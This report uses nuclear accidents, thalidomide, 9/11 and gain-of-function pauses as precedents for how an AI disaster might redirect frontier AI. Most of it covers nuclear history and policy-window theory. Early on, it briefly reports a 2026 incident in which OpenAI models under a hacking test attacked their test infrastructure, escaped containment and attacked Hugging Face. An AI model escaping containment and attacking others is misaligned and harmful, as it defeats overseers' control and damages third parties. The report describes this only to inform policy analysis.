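# Disasters that redirected other technologies as precedents for AI

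## The six cases and the steps from disaster to change

A serious disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI) might lead AI companies to slow down, leave only a few of them in the field, prompt governments to invest heavily in the technology, or have little effect on its development. No AI disaster on that scale has happened yet, so people who write about AI policy tend to reason from other technologies. Six precedents come up repeatedly: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima; the drug thalidomide; the attacks of September 11, 2001; and the pauses in gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread.

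This report compares the older cases with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training on huge amounts of text and other data until the model can write, program and reason across many subjects. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which take many steps on a computer by themselves to reach a goal set by a person. A power reactor makes electricity and thalidomide was a sedative, but one general-purpose model may help a chemist, a schoolchild and a thief, so it is less obvious what a public frightened by an AI accident would want to stop.

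An incident in July 2026 suggests what such an accident might look like on a small scale. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out of containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. Many observers called it a "warning shot", and OpenAI adopted the phrase too, according to *OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026), a report in the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine.

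A warning shot, in the loose sense most common in discussions of AI, is a harmful or alarming event, short of the worst case, that might lead people to act against a larger danger. Writers disagree about how much harm it takes. A glossary entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later catastrophes and so lowers the risk to humanity's survival. The Hugging Face incident was far less severe than that. A passage in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, from the same site, uses the term in the opposite way, for an event in which nothing bad happens, since otherwise people would call it a shot or a disaster. The same passage raises a more serious problem. If an event counts as a warning shot only once it has changed people's minds, then "warning shots change minds" is true by definition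 and predicts nothing. The loose definition avoids this problem by saying "might", which leaves open whether anyone heeds the warning, a matter of dispute in the case of AI.

### The six cases

The facts about the three nuclear accidents in the table below come from AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of alarming events in the history of several technologies. The last column gives the change that people usually credit to each event, though some of these attributions are doubtful.

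| Event | Date | What happened | Direct harm | Change usually credited to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | 1979 | A partial meltdown released some radioactive gas and iodine | Too small to measure | No new US nuclear plant began construction for decades |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine | 1986 | An explosion, meltdown and fire spread contamination across Europe | About 30 deaths within three months; a disputed estimate of 9,000 later cancer deaths | Italy closed its plants, Soviet construction slowed, and states agreed two treaties on nuclear accidents |
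| Fukushima, Japan | 2011 | An earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that cooled the reactors | A modelled estimate of 130 extra cancer deaths | Japan shut all its reactors and later reopened some; Germany decided to close all of its own |
| Thalidomide | 1957–1962 | Pregnant women took a sedative that damaged the fetus | Severe birth defects in 10,000 children or more | Stronger laws on testing and approving drugs before sale |
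| September 11 attacks, United States | 2001 | Hijackers crashed four airliners | Nearly 3,000 deaths | The USA Patriot Act, the Department of Homeland Security and wider surveillance |
| Gain-of-function pauses | 2012 and 2014 | Experiments made bird flu spread between ferrets; US government laboratories later mishandled dangerous pathogens | No known deaths | A voluntary pause by flu researchers, then a US funding pause that lasted until 2017 |

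The harm a disaster causes is a poor predictor of how much changes afterward. Three Mile Island had no measurable health effects, yet people still name it as the event that ended reactor construction in the United States. Experiments and laboratory lapses that, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody led to the pauses in gain-of-function research.

The list is also biased, since these six events are famous partly because something changed afterwards. A list of disasters that changed nothing would be longer and much less familiar. COVID-19 would be a strong candidate for it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong whose writers want a halt to frontier AI development, puts the pandemic's toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths. The essay points out that societies have since done surprisingly little to protect themselves from the next one, such as stockpiling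 protective equipment or monitoring wastewater. The six cases can therefore show how a disaster changes a technology, but they can't be used to estimate how often disasters do so.

### What counts as redirection

Redirection is a lasting change in how fast a technology develops, who develops it, or what people use it for. Each kind of change leaves evidence that can be counted.

Slowing is the most familiar change, and for nuclear power the natural measure is the number of new reactors that utilities order each year. Consolidation means that fewer organisations develop the technology. For drugs, it can be measured by counting the firms that launch new products each year, before and after a country adopts approval regulation, which bans the sale of a product until a public body has judged it acceptable. Such regulation may favour large firms because they can spread the cost of trials and paperwork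 over many products, while small firms cannot. A change of use means that the technology goes to new purposes or new customers, often the state, and public spending on it is the obvious sign. Disasters can also speed a technology up, most likely through a change of use, because a government that has just found an urgent purpose for a technology will usually pay for more of it.

All of these measures are imperfect. Mergers unrelated to regulation can reduce the number of firms, and public spending on almost everything rises over time, so a share of the budget is more informative than the amount spent. The forms can also occur together, since a costly new rule may both slow an industry and reduce the number of firms in it.

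The word "lasting" is harder to define. Japan reopened some of its reactors, and the American funding pause on gain-of-function research ended after about three years. Any cutoff in years between an interruption and a redirection would be arbitrary. A reasonable test is whether the change still holds after press coverage has faded and other people run the ministries.

### From event to change

An event redirects a technology only after several steps, and the process can stop at any of them. Harm occurs, or comes close enough to frighten people. The public and decision-makers notice it. Someone traces it to a technology and to the people or firm responsible. Enough people then demand action, and a response is ready to use, such as a draft law or an agency with suitable powers. Finally, the industry and the state either adopt the response and change what they build and buy, or resist it until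 it fades.

A disaster's visibility, meaning how plainly the public and decision-makers can see the harm, can differ from its severity. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid and cut electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was technically sophisticated but made little impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked up the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued and panicked at petrol stations, and the White House stepped in. The disruption to ordinary life made the attack more visible than any physical damage would have.

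Attribution, the tracing of a harm to a technology and to those responsible, can have effects even when it is wrong. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although the disease came from feeding cattle meat-and-bone meal and had nothing to do with genetic modification. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* similarly argues that the response to a disaster depends on whether people perceive AI as the cause.

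The demand for action after a disaster can also work against restraint. The essay treats "backlash", meaning hostility to further development of the technology, as a separate condition. After September 11, the demand was for more surveillance technology. A disaster that seems to call for better defences may raise spending on the technology that caused it.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists have studied the middle of this chain, from notice to response, more than the rest. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon examined why some issues reach the top of a government's agenda while others, just as serious, wait for years. His answer, based on interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy, became known as the multiple streams framework.

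*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, divides policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and worked-out solutions, which officials, academics and lobbyists develop whether or not anyone is asking for them. The political stream includes the national mood and who holds office. The three streams develop largely independently. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide for a short period, called a policy window. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who have invested time and money in a particular proposal, try to join the three before the window closes. On this account, a solution often exists before the problem it is eventually used to address.

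A window can open because a statistic worsens, or because of a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes a problem up the agenda. Kingdon thought such events had little effect without what he called an accompaniment, such as an idea already in circulation or a second event soon after the first. In his transport interviews, every mention of air accidents came in 1979, just after a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago and two aircraft had collided over San Diego. Road accidents were the greater danger throughout, but they rarely produce a focusing event because they kill a few people at a time in many places.

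Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, made the idea narrower and easier to test. His *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He kept the word "potential" because we can only tell how much an event focused attention by looking at what happened afterwards. This is also a sensible way to avoid the circularity in the term "warning shot".

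Birkland's clearest example is the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which struck a reef in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. Television showed many pictures of birds covered in oil. Birkland argued that public outrage broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over laws on cleaning up oil spills. The Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990 and phased in double hulls for tankers. Three Mile Island produced no comparable images and had less concrete results, in a political climate that was already polarised.

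In a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland called his earlier theory too mechanical. He had assumed that a disaster makes the causes of a problem clearer, so that people learn from it and fix what failed. He now thinks that a large event soon becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits it. Events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, and some produce no change.

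Kingdon's framework also has weaknesses. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the literature on it, but only 334 said in their abstracts that they applied or tested it. They repeat an earlier complaint that scholars use the same terms but define them differently. With such loose terms, almost any reform can look in hindsight like three streams meeting. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the framework does not easily explain why so many policy areas go so long without change. The framework seems most useful as a list of things to look for after a disaster. A case that fits it is only weak evidence that the disaster caused what followed, and a technology can reach the agenda, or even become subject to a new law, without being redirected.

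### Testing whether the event was the cause

An event caused a change if, without the event, the change would have come later, in another form, or not at all. Nobody can observe the world without the event, so historians and economists look for substitutes for that world.

The trend before the event is the easiest of these to check. If reactor orders had already been falling for years, the accident can explain only the decline beyond that trend. This check seriously weakens the popular story of Three Mile Island. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that building new civilian nuclear plants in the United States was effectively no longer an option by 1974, five years before the accident. AI Impacts likewise describes the accident as reinforcing a tightening of safety rules that was already under way.

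A comparison group helps where the trend is hard to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual orders fall from ten to two in the country that had the accident, and from ten to four in a similar country that did not. The second country presumably lost its six orders to causes that both shared, such as high interest rates or weak demand for electricity, so only two of the first country's eight lost orders are attributable to the accident. This subtraction works only if the accident did not affect orders in the second country, which is rarely true after a famous disaster. Fukushima reopened arguments about nuclear power in Europe and the United States as well as in Japan. If fear of the accident also cut orders in the comparison country, the method understates the effect. But countries drew different conclusions from the same accident, which suggests that domestic factors decided their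 responses.

Results also lag behind decisions. A nuclear plant takes many years to build, so the plants that open shortly after an accident reflect decisions made long before it. A count of openings would show no effect at first, while orders and cancellations would show one much sooner. Birkland looked for effects on the political agenda within two years of an event, which is a reasonable period for studying attention but far too short for studying an industry. A longer lag also gives other causes more time to affect the result.

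A very short lag can also reveal that people wanted a law's provisions before the disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of September 11, before any commission had studied how the attacks had succeeded. It could act that quickly because the political right had wanted many of the provisions, perhaps most, for years, so the attacks explain the law's timing far better than its contents.

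## Three Mile Island and the cost of building reactors

Utilities in the United States had very nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident can't have been the main reason they stopped. Popular accounts still blame it for the decline of nuclear power in the country. In these accounts, a frightened public demanded tougher safety rules, and the rules made reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities stopped ordering them. There is some truth in each step, but it is less clear how much the accident added to the troubles the industry already had.

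### The accident and the public reaction

In 1979 the utility Metropolitan Edison had two reactors on Three Mile Island, in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On March 28 the core of Unit 2 overheated and partly melted, but the containment structure kept in nearly all of the radiation. According to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored but did not control, a team from three federal agencies estimated that May that the highest dose anyone outside the plant could have received was under 100 millirems. The threshold for giving people protective medicine was 10,000 millirems. The team expected about one extra cancer death among everyone living within fifty miles.

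Some critics thought the official figures were far too low. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist who represented an antinuclear group, told a congressional subcommittee that hundreds or even thousands of people might die, because still air had carried the radiation past the nearest monitors. NRC officials answered that aerial surveys had followed the radiation until it faded to background levels, and that the levels had fallen with distance from the plant. That seems a good answer to Kepford's particular theory, although few instruments were in place during the first days.

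People who lived nearby knew none of this at the time, and the authorities contradicted one another. A vice president of Metropolitan Edison said the accident was not serious, and a company spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown". Soon afterwards the NRC said a meltdown was possible. Federal and state health officials then disagreed about potassium iodide, a drug that stops the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. The federal government rushed more than 230,000 bottles of it to Harrisburg, and Joseph Califano, the health secretary, urged the state to hand it out. Pennsylvania refused and left the bottles in a warehouse, because the radiation readings were far too low to justify using the drug and officials feared a panic. In a survey of 1,500 households that summer, 60% of respondents called the utility's public statements "totally useless".

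The thriller *The China Syndrome* had opened in more than 600 American cinemas twelve days before the accident. In the film, a television reporter witnesses a near accident at a nuclear plant, the plant's owner dismisses it as a routine malfunction, and a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Journalists covering the real accident often compared it to the film. During the first week, Three Mile Island took up 40% of American television's evening news.

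Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at about 45%. Support recovered briefly after a few months and then fell again, partly because the official report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage. Among the changes attributed to Three Mile Island, this shift in opinion has the strongest evidence of cause, because it happened too quickly to be explained by slow causes such as the price of electricity. The film *The China Syndrome* is harder to rule out because it was released in the same month, and the polls cannot separate its effect from that of the accident.

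The accident also frightened a public that had been hearing arguments about nuclear safety for a decade. In a 1960 national telephone survey, 64% of people favoured using atomic power to make electricity and only 6% opposed it. Fallout from bomb tests then made people worry about low doses of radiation, and in the early 1970s scientists argued publicly about whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in 1972. Walker cites an estimate that print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400% between 1972 and 1976. Earlier American reactor accidents, including some that killed people, had attracted far less attention. By 1979 an organised movement with lawyers, experts and a well-known spokesman could tell the public at once what the accident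 meant.

### How a safety rule becomes a cost

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House kept out anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission took more than 150 depositions, and its report in October 1979 harshly criticized Metropolitan Edison and its parent company, the reactor's manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox, and the NRC.

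The commission attributed the accident more to people than to equipment. A relief valve and some control-room indicator lights had caused problems, but the commission thought the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It found that the industry and its regulator, the NRC, had focused so heavily on equipment safety that they neglected operator training and management quality. The commission took no position on whether the country should build more reactors, but it wrote that doing so would require fundamental changes in both the industry and the NRC.

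Better training and management are cheap compared with a reactor. The expensive changes were the ones the NRC required in the plants themselves, particularly in half-built plants. An engineer can move a pipe on a drawing in an afternoon, but once the pipe is in place, the same change may mean tearing out finished work, redoing the calculations for connected parts, and waiting for an inspector to approve the result. American reactors were unusually exposed to this problem because some utilities had begun construction with as little as 10% of the design complete. That figure comes from *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), which argues that the accident was not the main cause but accepts that the resulting rules raised costs and delayed some plants.

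Koomey and Hultman's data on construction times show a hint of the effect. Among reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, the quickest took about five years to build. The shortest construction time rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. Koomey and Hultman suggest that the 1973 and 1974 reactors were so far along when the new rules arrived that they needed costly alterations, whereas later ones were easier to adapt. They call the pattern suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right, since the same utilities were also short of money and had more generating capacity than they needed, and some slowed construction for those reasons.

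Delay is expensive even if the new equipment costs nothing. A utility borrows heavily to build a reactor and earns nothing from it until it runs, so interest accumulates throughout construction. In an invented example, a utility building a $2 billion reactor has borrowed and spent $1 billion when a new rule stops work for two years. At 10% interest, the debt grows to $1.1 billion after one year and $1.21 billion after two, so the delay adds $210 million, or about a tenth of the plant's planned price. The full cost would be higher, because inflation raises the price of the remaining work, the utility has to keep some staff on the site, and it may have to buy the electricity the reactor was supposed to produce.

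The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 5%, the same two-year delay would add about $103 million. At 20%, roughly where American interest rates peaked between 1979 and 1981, it would add $440 million. So even if the accident caused the whole delay, most of the cost at the higher rate arises because the delay coincided with expensive credit, which the accident did not cause. Such a cost can't be neatly divided between the accident and the economy, which is one good reason to share Koomey and Hultman's doubt that anyone will ever establish the exact division.

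### The decline before the accident

New orders peaked in 1973, six years before the accident. The table's figures up to 1978 come from Walker, who gives no separate totals for 1969, 1970 and 1974. The last row is based on Koomey and Hultman, who date the last order to 1978.

| Period | Reactors ordered by US utilities |
|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 22 |
| 1966–1968 | 68 |
| 1971 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 |
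| 1975–1978 | 11 |
| After 1978 | None for decades |

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. They ordered four times as many in 1973 alone as in the four years from 1975 to 1978.

The boom had depended on underpriced plants and on an untested assumption that bigger ones would produce cheaper power. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on it but hoped to create a market. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Manufacturers also began selling reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had operated one larger than about 200. Some of the later rise in costs was therefore probably just the true cost of large reactors becoming known.

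After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, utilities cut their plans for nuclear plants despite political support for building more. President Richard Nixon wanted far more nuclear power to end the country's dependence on foreign energy, and his successor, Gerald Ford, set a goal of 200 major plants within ten years. But expensive oil drained the utilities' finances, inflation raised the cost of borrowing, and a recession reduced the demand for electricity. Utilities cut their plans for coal plants too, but nuclear plants suffered more because they cost more to build and a larger share of their total cost came before they had sold any power.

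The fall in demand growth was especially damaging. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, electricity use grew by about 7% a year, enough to almost double demand in ten years, and utilities planned for that to continue. Growth then fell to about 3%, which raises demand by only about a third in ten years. A utility that had planned to double its capacity over the decade would have needed only about a third of the plants it planned to add. Utilities usually aim to have 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest time of the year. According to Koomey and Hultman, this margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

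Utilities responded quickly, and by late 1975 they had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they were building or planning and cancelled nine more. In early 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had predicted that the country would have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000. Five years later the Department of Energy expected 500 at most, and perhaps only 200. In March 1978, a year before the accident, *Business Week* warned that the nuclear industry might collapse within ten years.

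The cancellations support the same conclusion. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, so something else was already ending many projects. But the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 60% would have survived without the accident. Some of the later cancellations probably just made official what utilities had in effect decided when they postponed the plants in the mid-1970s. Others may have been viable projects that the new rules and delays made too expensive. A better test would compare plants that were equally far along in 1979 but belonged to utilities with different needs for power. In 2011, Koomey and Hultman suggested a similar state-by-state analysis of how construction times varied with growth in demand.

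Costs and construction times also grew in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had no comparable accident. The popular story that Three Mile Island raised the cost of building reactors leaves out this comparison, although regulators in those countries may have tightened their rules in response to the accident.

Economics and public fear both helped end the growth of nuclear power. Fears about safety and the environment had slowed the industry well before 1979. In 1971 a court ruled against the Atomic Energy Commission in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Environmental groups wanted the commission to examine the plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly. The ruling applied to every nuclear plant then under construction or awaiting a licence. *Forbes* magazine wrote in 1975 that the antinuclear coalition had "certainly slowed the expansion of nuclear power".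 The decline began before the accident, which is evidence that the accident didn't cause it, but not that public fear played no part.

The accident could also have prevented a later recovery in demand for reactors. This is harder to test, because it depends on when utilities would have wanted reactors again. They had too much capacity until at least 1984, so a recovery before then seems unlikely. By then the market had also changed, because a 1978 law had opened electricity generation to independent companies, whose investors had to bear the risk of cost overruns instead of passing it on to customers. Output from generators outside the utilities grew more than fivefold between 1979 and 1995. Such investors have good reason to avoid a plant that takes a decade to build, whether or not the public fears it. Some researchers date the real break in American reactor growth to Chernobyl in 1986,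 which would make the effect of Three Mile Island even smaller.

The accident probably did the most harm to reactors already under construction. It raised their costs by an amount nobody has measured well, and it likely led to the cancellation of some that were already in trouble. It had much less effect on new orders, because few were being placed. It also did lasting damage to the industry's credibility, because it had assured the public that such an accident could not happen in the United States.

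### An industry on probation

The accident damaged the credibility of every company with a reactor. Jon Payne, the editor of the trade magazine *Nuclear News*, told readers in 1979 that it had put nuclear energy "on probation". Most Americans could not tell a careful utility from a careless one, and a second accident anywhere would have hurt all the companies. Each therefore had a financial reason to care how the others ran their reactors, even where they did not compete for customers.

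The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which utilities inspect one another's plants and share the ratings. Its inspectors had an advantage over the government's because they knew how reactors worked in practice. The NRC reorganised after the accident, but its internal reports later found that it often failed to inspect plants at all and that its inspectors sometimes lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed changing. Whether AI companies would police one another this way depends partly on whether the public would blame all of them for one company's failure.

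### The restart of Unit 1

The accident destroyed Unit 2 but left Unit 1 undamaged, and Unit 1 was still producing electricity forty years later. Its owner, Exelon, closed it in 2019, fifteen years before its licence was due to expire, because it was losing money and the Pennsylvania legislature would not subsidise it.

In 2024 Constellation Energy, a former subsidiary of Exelon, announced that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart the reactor, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, under a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft. The federal government has lent $1 billion towards the project. It is one of three such restarts under way, according to the Associated Press report *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (McDermott, 2026). The other two are Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, where Google is working with the owner. Palisades will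 probably be the first commercial reactor known to generate electricity again after its owner began to decommission it. Its owner began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused when a fuel assembly tilted.

Three Mile Island's restart has passed several regulatory steps. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia. New connections can take longer than the repairs. In September the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation has also asked the NRC for an exemption and three licence amendments to operate the plant again. Its chief executive expects the reactor to return in the second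 half of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). The reactor would supply 835 megawatts, and the company wants to keep it running until 2054.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which recruited Nader in 1972, told McDermott that the owners restarting old plants are not spending enough to make them safe. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objects to the federal loans for the restarts, arguing that companies with so much demand for their power don't need them.

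All three plants closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity cost too much. Technology companies will now pay extra for large amounts of carbon-free power from two of them to run data centres. Microsoft's agreement to do so is why a reactor is returning to service at Three Mile Island, the site of the country's worst commercial nuclear accident. The Trump administration also wants more nuclear power for AI.

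## Chernobyl, rival industries and the first treaties

Chernobyl was a far worse accident than Three Mile Island and is a better candidate for the event that stopped the growth of nuclear power worldwide. Three economists argue that coal, oil and gas interests helped stop that growth by turning public fear against a competitor. The evidence that those interests tried is fairly good. But reactor orders began falling in the 1970s, so it is much less certain that the accident explains why countries stopped adding reactors. The accident's clearest result was two treaties, which governments agreed on within five months.

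### The accident and the Soviet silence

The accident happened on April 26, 1986, at a plant in the north of Soviet Ukraine, during what Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, calls a routine safety exercise. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) describes the exercise. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbines, which keep spinning for a while after a shutdown, could drive the cooling pumps in a power cut for the 30 to 50 seconds the diesel generators needed to start. The electricity utility in Kiev still needed power, so the reactor ran at half output for most of a day before the test. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and so weakens the chain reaction, built up in the core. When the operators reduced the power further, it fell almost to zero. To raise it again, they pulled out nearly all the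 control rods, against the plant's rules.

The reactor's design made this extremely dangerous. In most reactors the chain reaction weakens when the cooling water boils away, but in this Soviet type, the RBMK, it grew stronger. The power surged, two explosions lifted the reactor's cover, and graphite from the core burned for about ten days. The plant had no proper containment building because enclosing such a tall reactor would have doubled the cost. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it, but nobody had fixed the flaw.

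The Soviet government waited 36 hours before it told local residents about the accident. It told other countries nothing until April 28, when workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation and the Swedish government pressed Moscow for an explanation. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, Soviet leaders then admitted the accident but played it down, and they disclosed its full extent only on August 25. The secrecy failed because the fallout reached other countries, which could detect it with their own instruments and trace it to the Soviet Union without Soviet help.

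The disaster also disrupted ordinary life far from Ukraine. Radioactive rain fell on parts of Scotland and Wales, and the British government restricted produce from nearly 10,000 farms with more than 4 million sheep. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. Good polls from the time are scarce, but in Finland the share of people who viewed nuclear energy favourably fell from 35% to 22%, and the share who viewed it unfavourably rose from 32% to 44%.

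### Reactor growth before and after 1986

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in a draft of *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* marked as preliminary, compared the growth of nuclear power in 34 countries before and after the Chernobyl accident. They measured growth as the yearly change in the number of reactors operating in each country, so a closure cancels out an opening. Fifteen of the countries were democracies in 1985, according to a standard index of political systems, and they had 294 of the 363 reactors then operating.

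The table shows how much yearly growth changed after the accident, in reactors per country, under three methods of calculation.

| Method | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of before and after | −0.7 | 0 |
| Allowing for national income | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Allowing for each country's own trend | −1.0 | −0.3 |

The average democracy had been adding about one reactor a year, so these figures amount to a complete or nearly complete stop. The largest drop is more than one reactor because that estimate accounts for income. Richer countries tend to build more reactors, so it compares actual growth with the faster growth that rising incomes would have brought.

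The contrast between democracies and other countries is less informative than it seems. Democracies were building reactors faster, so they had more growth to lose. The classification also dates from 1985, so it counts South Korea and Taiwan as non-democracies, although both became democracies soon afterwards. Japan was a democracy throughout and kept building reactors.

### How a rival industry can use public fear

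American coal companies, mining unions and railways were already lobbying together in the 1960s against federal programmes to make nuclear power competitive. According to Makarin and colleagues, Chernobyl made such lobbying more effective. A politician who opposes a popular technology loses votes, and a campaign donation may not make up for them. Once voters fear the technology, opposing it loses few votes, so the same donation may be enough to change the politician's decision. In theory, the rival industry could then spend more because each dollar achieves more, or spend less because it needs fewer dollars to win.

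Their main evidence covers 37,203 decisions by members of Congress to vote for, vote against or miss a nuclear bill between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member's record at different times, so fixed differences between members can't explain the results. Before Chernobyl, a member who received more fossil-fuel money was, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power and more likely to miss the vote. Afterwards, more fossil-fuel money was associated with more anti-nuclear votes. The change appeared in the first elections after the accident and was strongest on bills where the vote was close, where a lobbyist would most want influence.

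This doesn't prove that the money changed any votes, because companies choose whom to support. Before the accident, members who received more fossil-fuel money were more likely to vote for nuclear power on the 37 bills that most directly affected its development. Makarin and colleagues suggest that the companies were trying to win over members who supported nuclear power. After the accident, the companies may have given instead to members who had already turned against it, in which case the members' views led to the donations.

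Donations from fossil-fuel firms also rose after the accident. Compared with other firms, they gave about 40% more in the 1986 election cycle and 49% more over the following decade. These percentages are uncertain because most firms gave nothing in most cycles. The amounts given by donors did not measurably rise, so the increase came mainly from more firms starting to donate. The 1986 cycle also began more than a year before the accident, and oil prices collapsed during it after Saudi Arabia tripled its output in 1985. An oil company that was losing money in 1986 had reasons to lobby Congress that were unrelated to Chernobyl.

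Newspapers may have been another channel. Makarin and colleagues examined the three best-selling dailies in each state and used ChatGPT to sort their articles on nuclear energy by attitude. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, but newspapers that already carried more of their advertising published more anti-nuclear articles, roughly a fifth more for twice the share of advertising. Editors may have wanted to please their advertisers, but the same pattern could arise because papers in coal and oil regions had many readers whose jobs depended on those industries.

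In Britain, politicians' ties to a rival industry were public, because trade unions sponsored Labour members of Parliament. The miners had lost an eleven-month strike in 1985, and Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend on them less. After Chernobyl, MPs sponsored by mining unions increased their anti-nuclear speeches by about 1.5 a year more than other MPs did. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The mining-sponsored MPs did not speak more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for public health is an unlikely explanation.

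The timing of the speeches fits less well, because they increased in 1987, in the run-up to a general election, rather than in the months just after the accident. Of the anti-nuclear speeches between 1983 and 1989, 10% mentioned Chernobyl and 43% mentioned coal. British mines employed 114,000 people at the end of 1985 and 49,000 in 1990, so these MPs had good reason to attack a competitor even without the accident. Parliament hardly ever voted on nuclear questions, and nothing connects the speeches to a decision about a reactor.

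An alternative explanation is opposition from environmentalists. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Many leading environmental thinkers of the time preferred coal to nuclear power. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because some fossil-fuel money went to environmental groups. In 1970 the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which strongly opposed nuclear power.

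Makarin and colleagues presented a later version of their work in January 2025, with added evidence from the Soviet Union and China. In their abstract for the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), they name both public fear and the fossil-fuel lobby as important contributors to the decline. They also report that democracies had more news coverage of the disaster. Fear and lobbying together seem a better explanation than lobbying alone, since the lobbyists needed the fear to succeed.

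### The delay between ordering and opening

The most serious problem with the research is that it counts reactors in operation, which reflect decisions made many years earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country orders ten reactors every year until 1975 and then stops, and that each takes eleven years to build. The number in operation rises by ten every year until 1986 and then stays flat. A comparison of the years before and after Chernobyl would show growth stopping suddenly and completely, even though the accident had nothing to do with it.

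The United States came close to this pattern. Orders there collapsed after 1973, but the number of reactors in operation kept rising into the 1980s as builders finished those ordered earlier. Makarin and colleagues treat this rise as evidence that nuclear power was still growing rapidly despite Three Mile Island. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes from their graph that the accident had very little effect on construction, a conclusion the graph can't support. Makarin and colleagues also extend the pre-1986 trend to estimate that the United States lost 173 reactors because of Chernobyl. The country had only 90 reactors in 1985, and its utilities had not ordered one for seven years.

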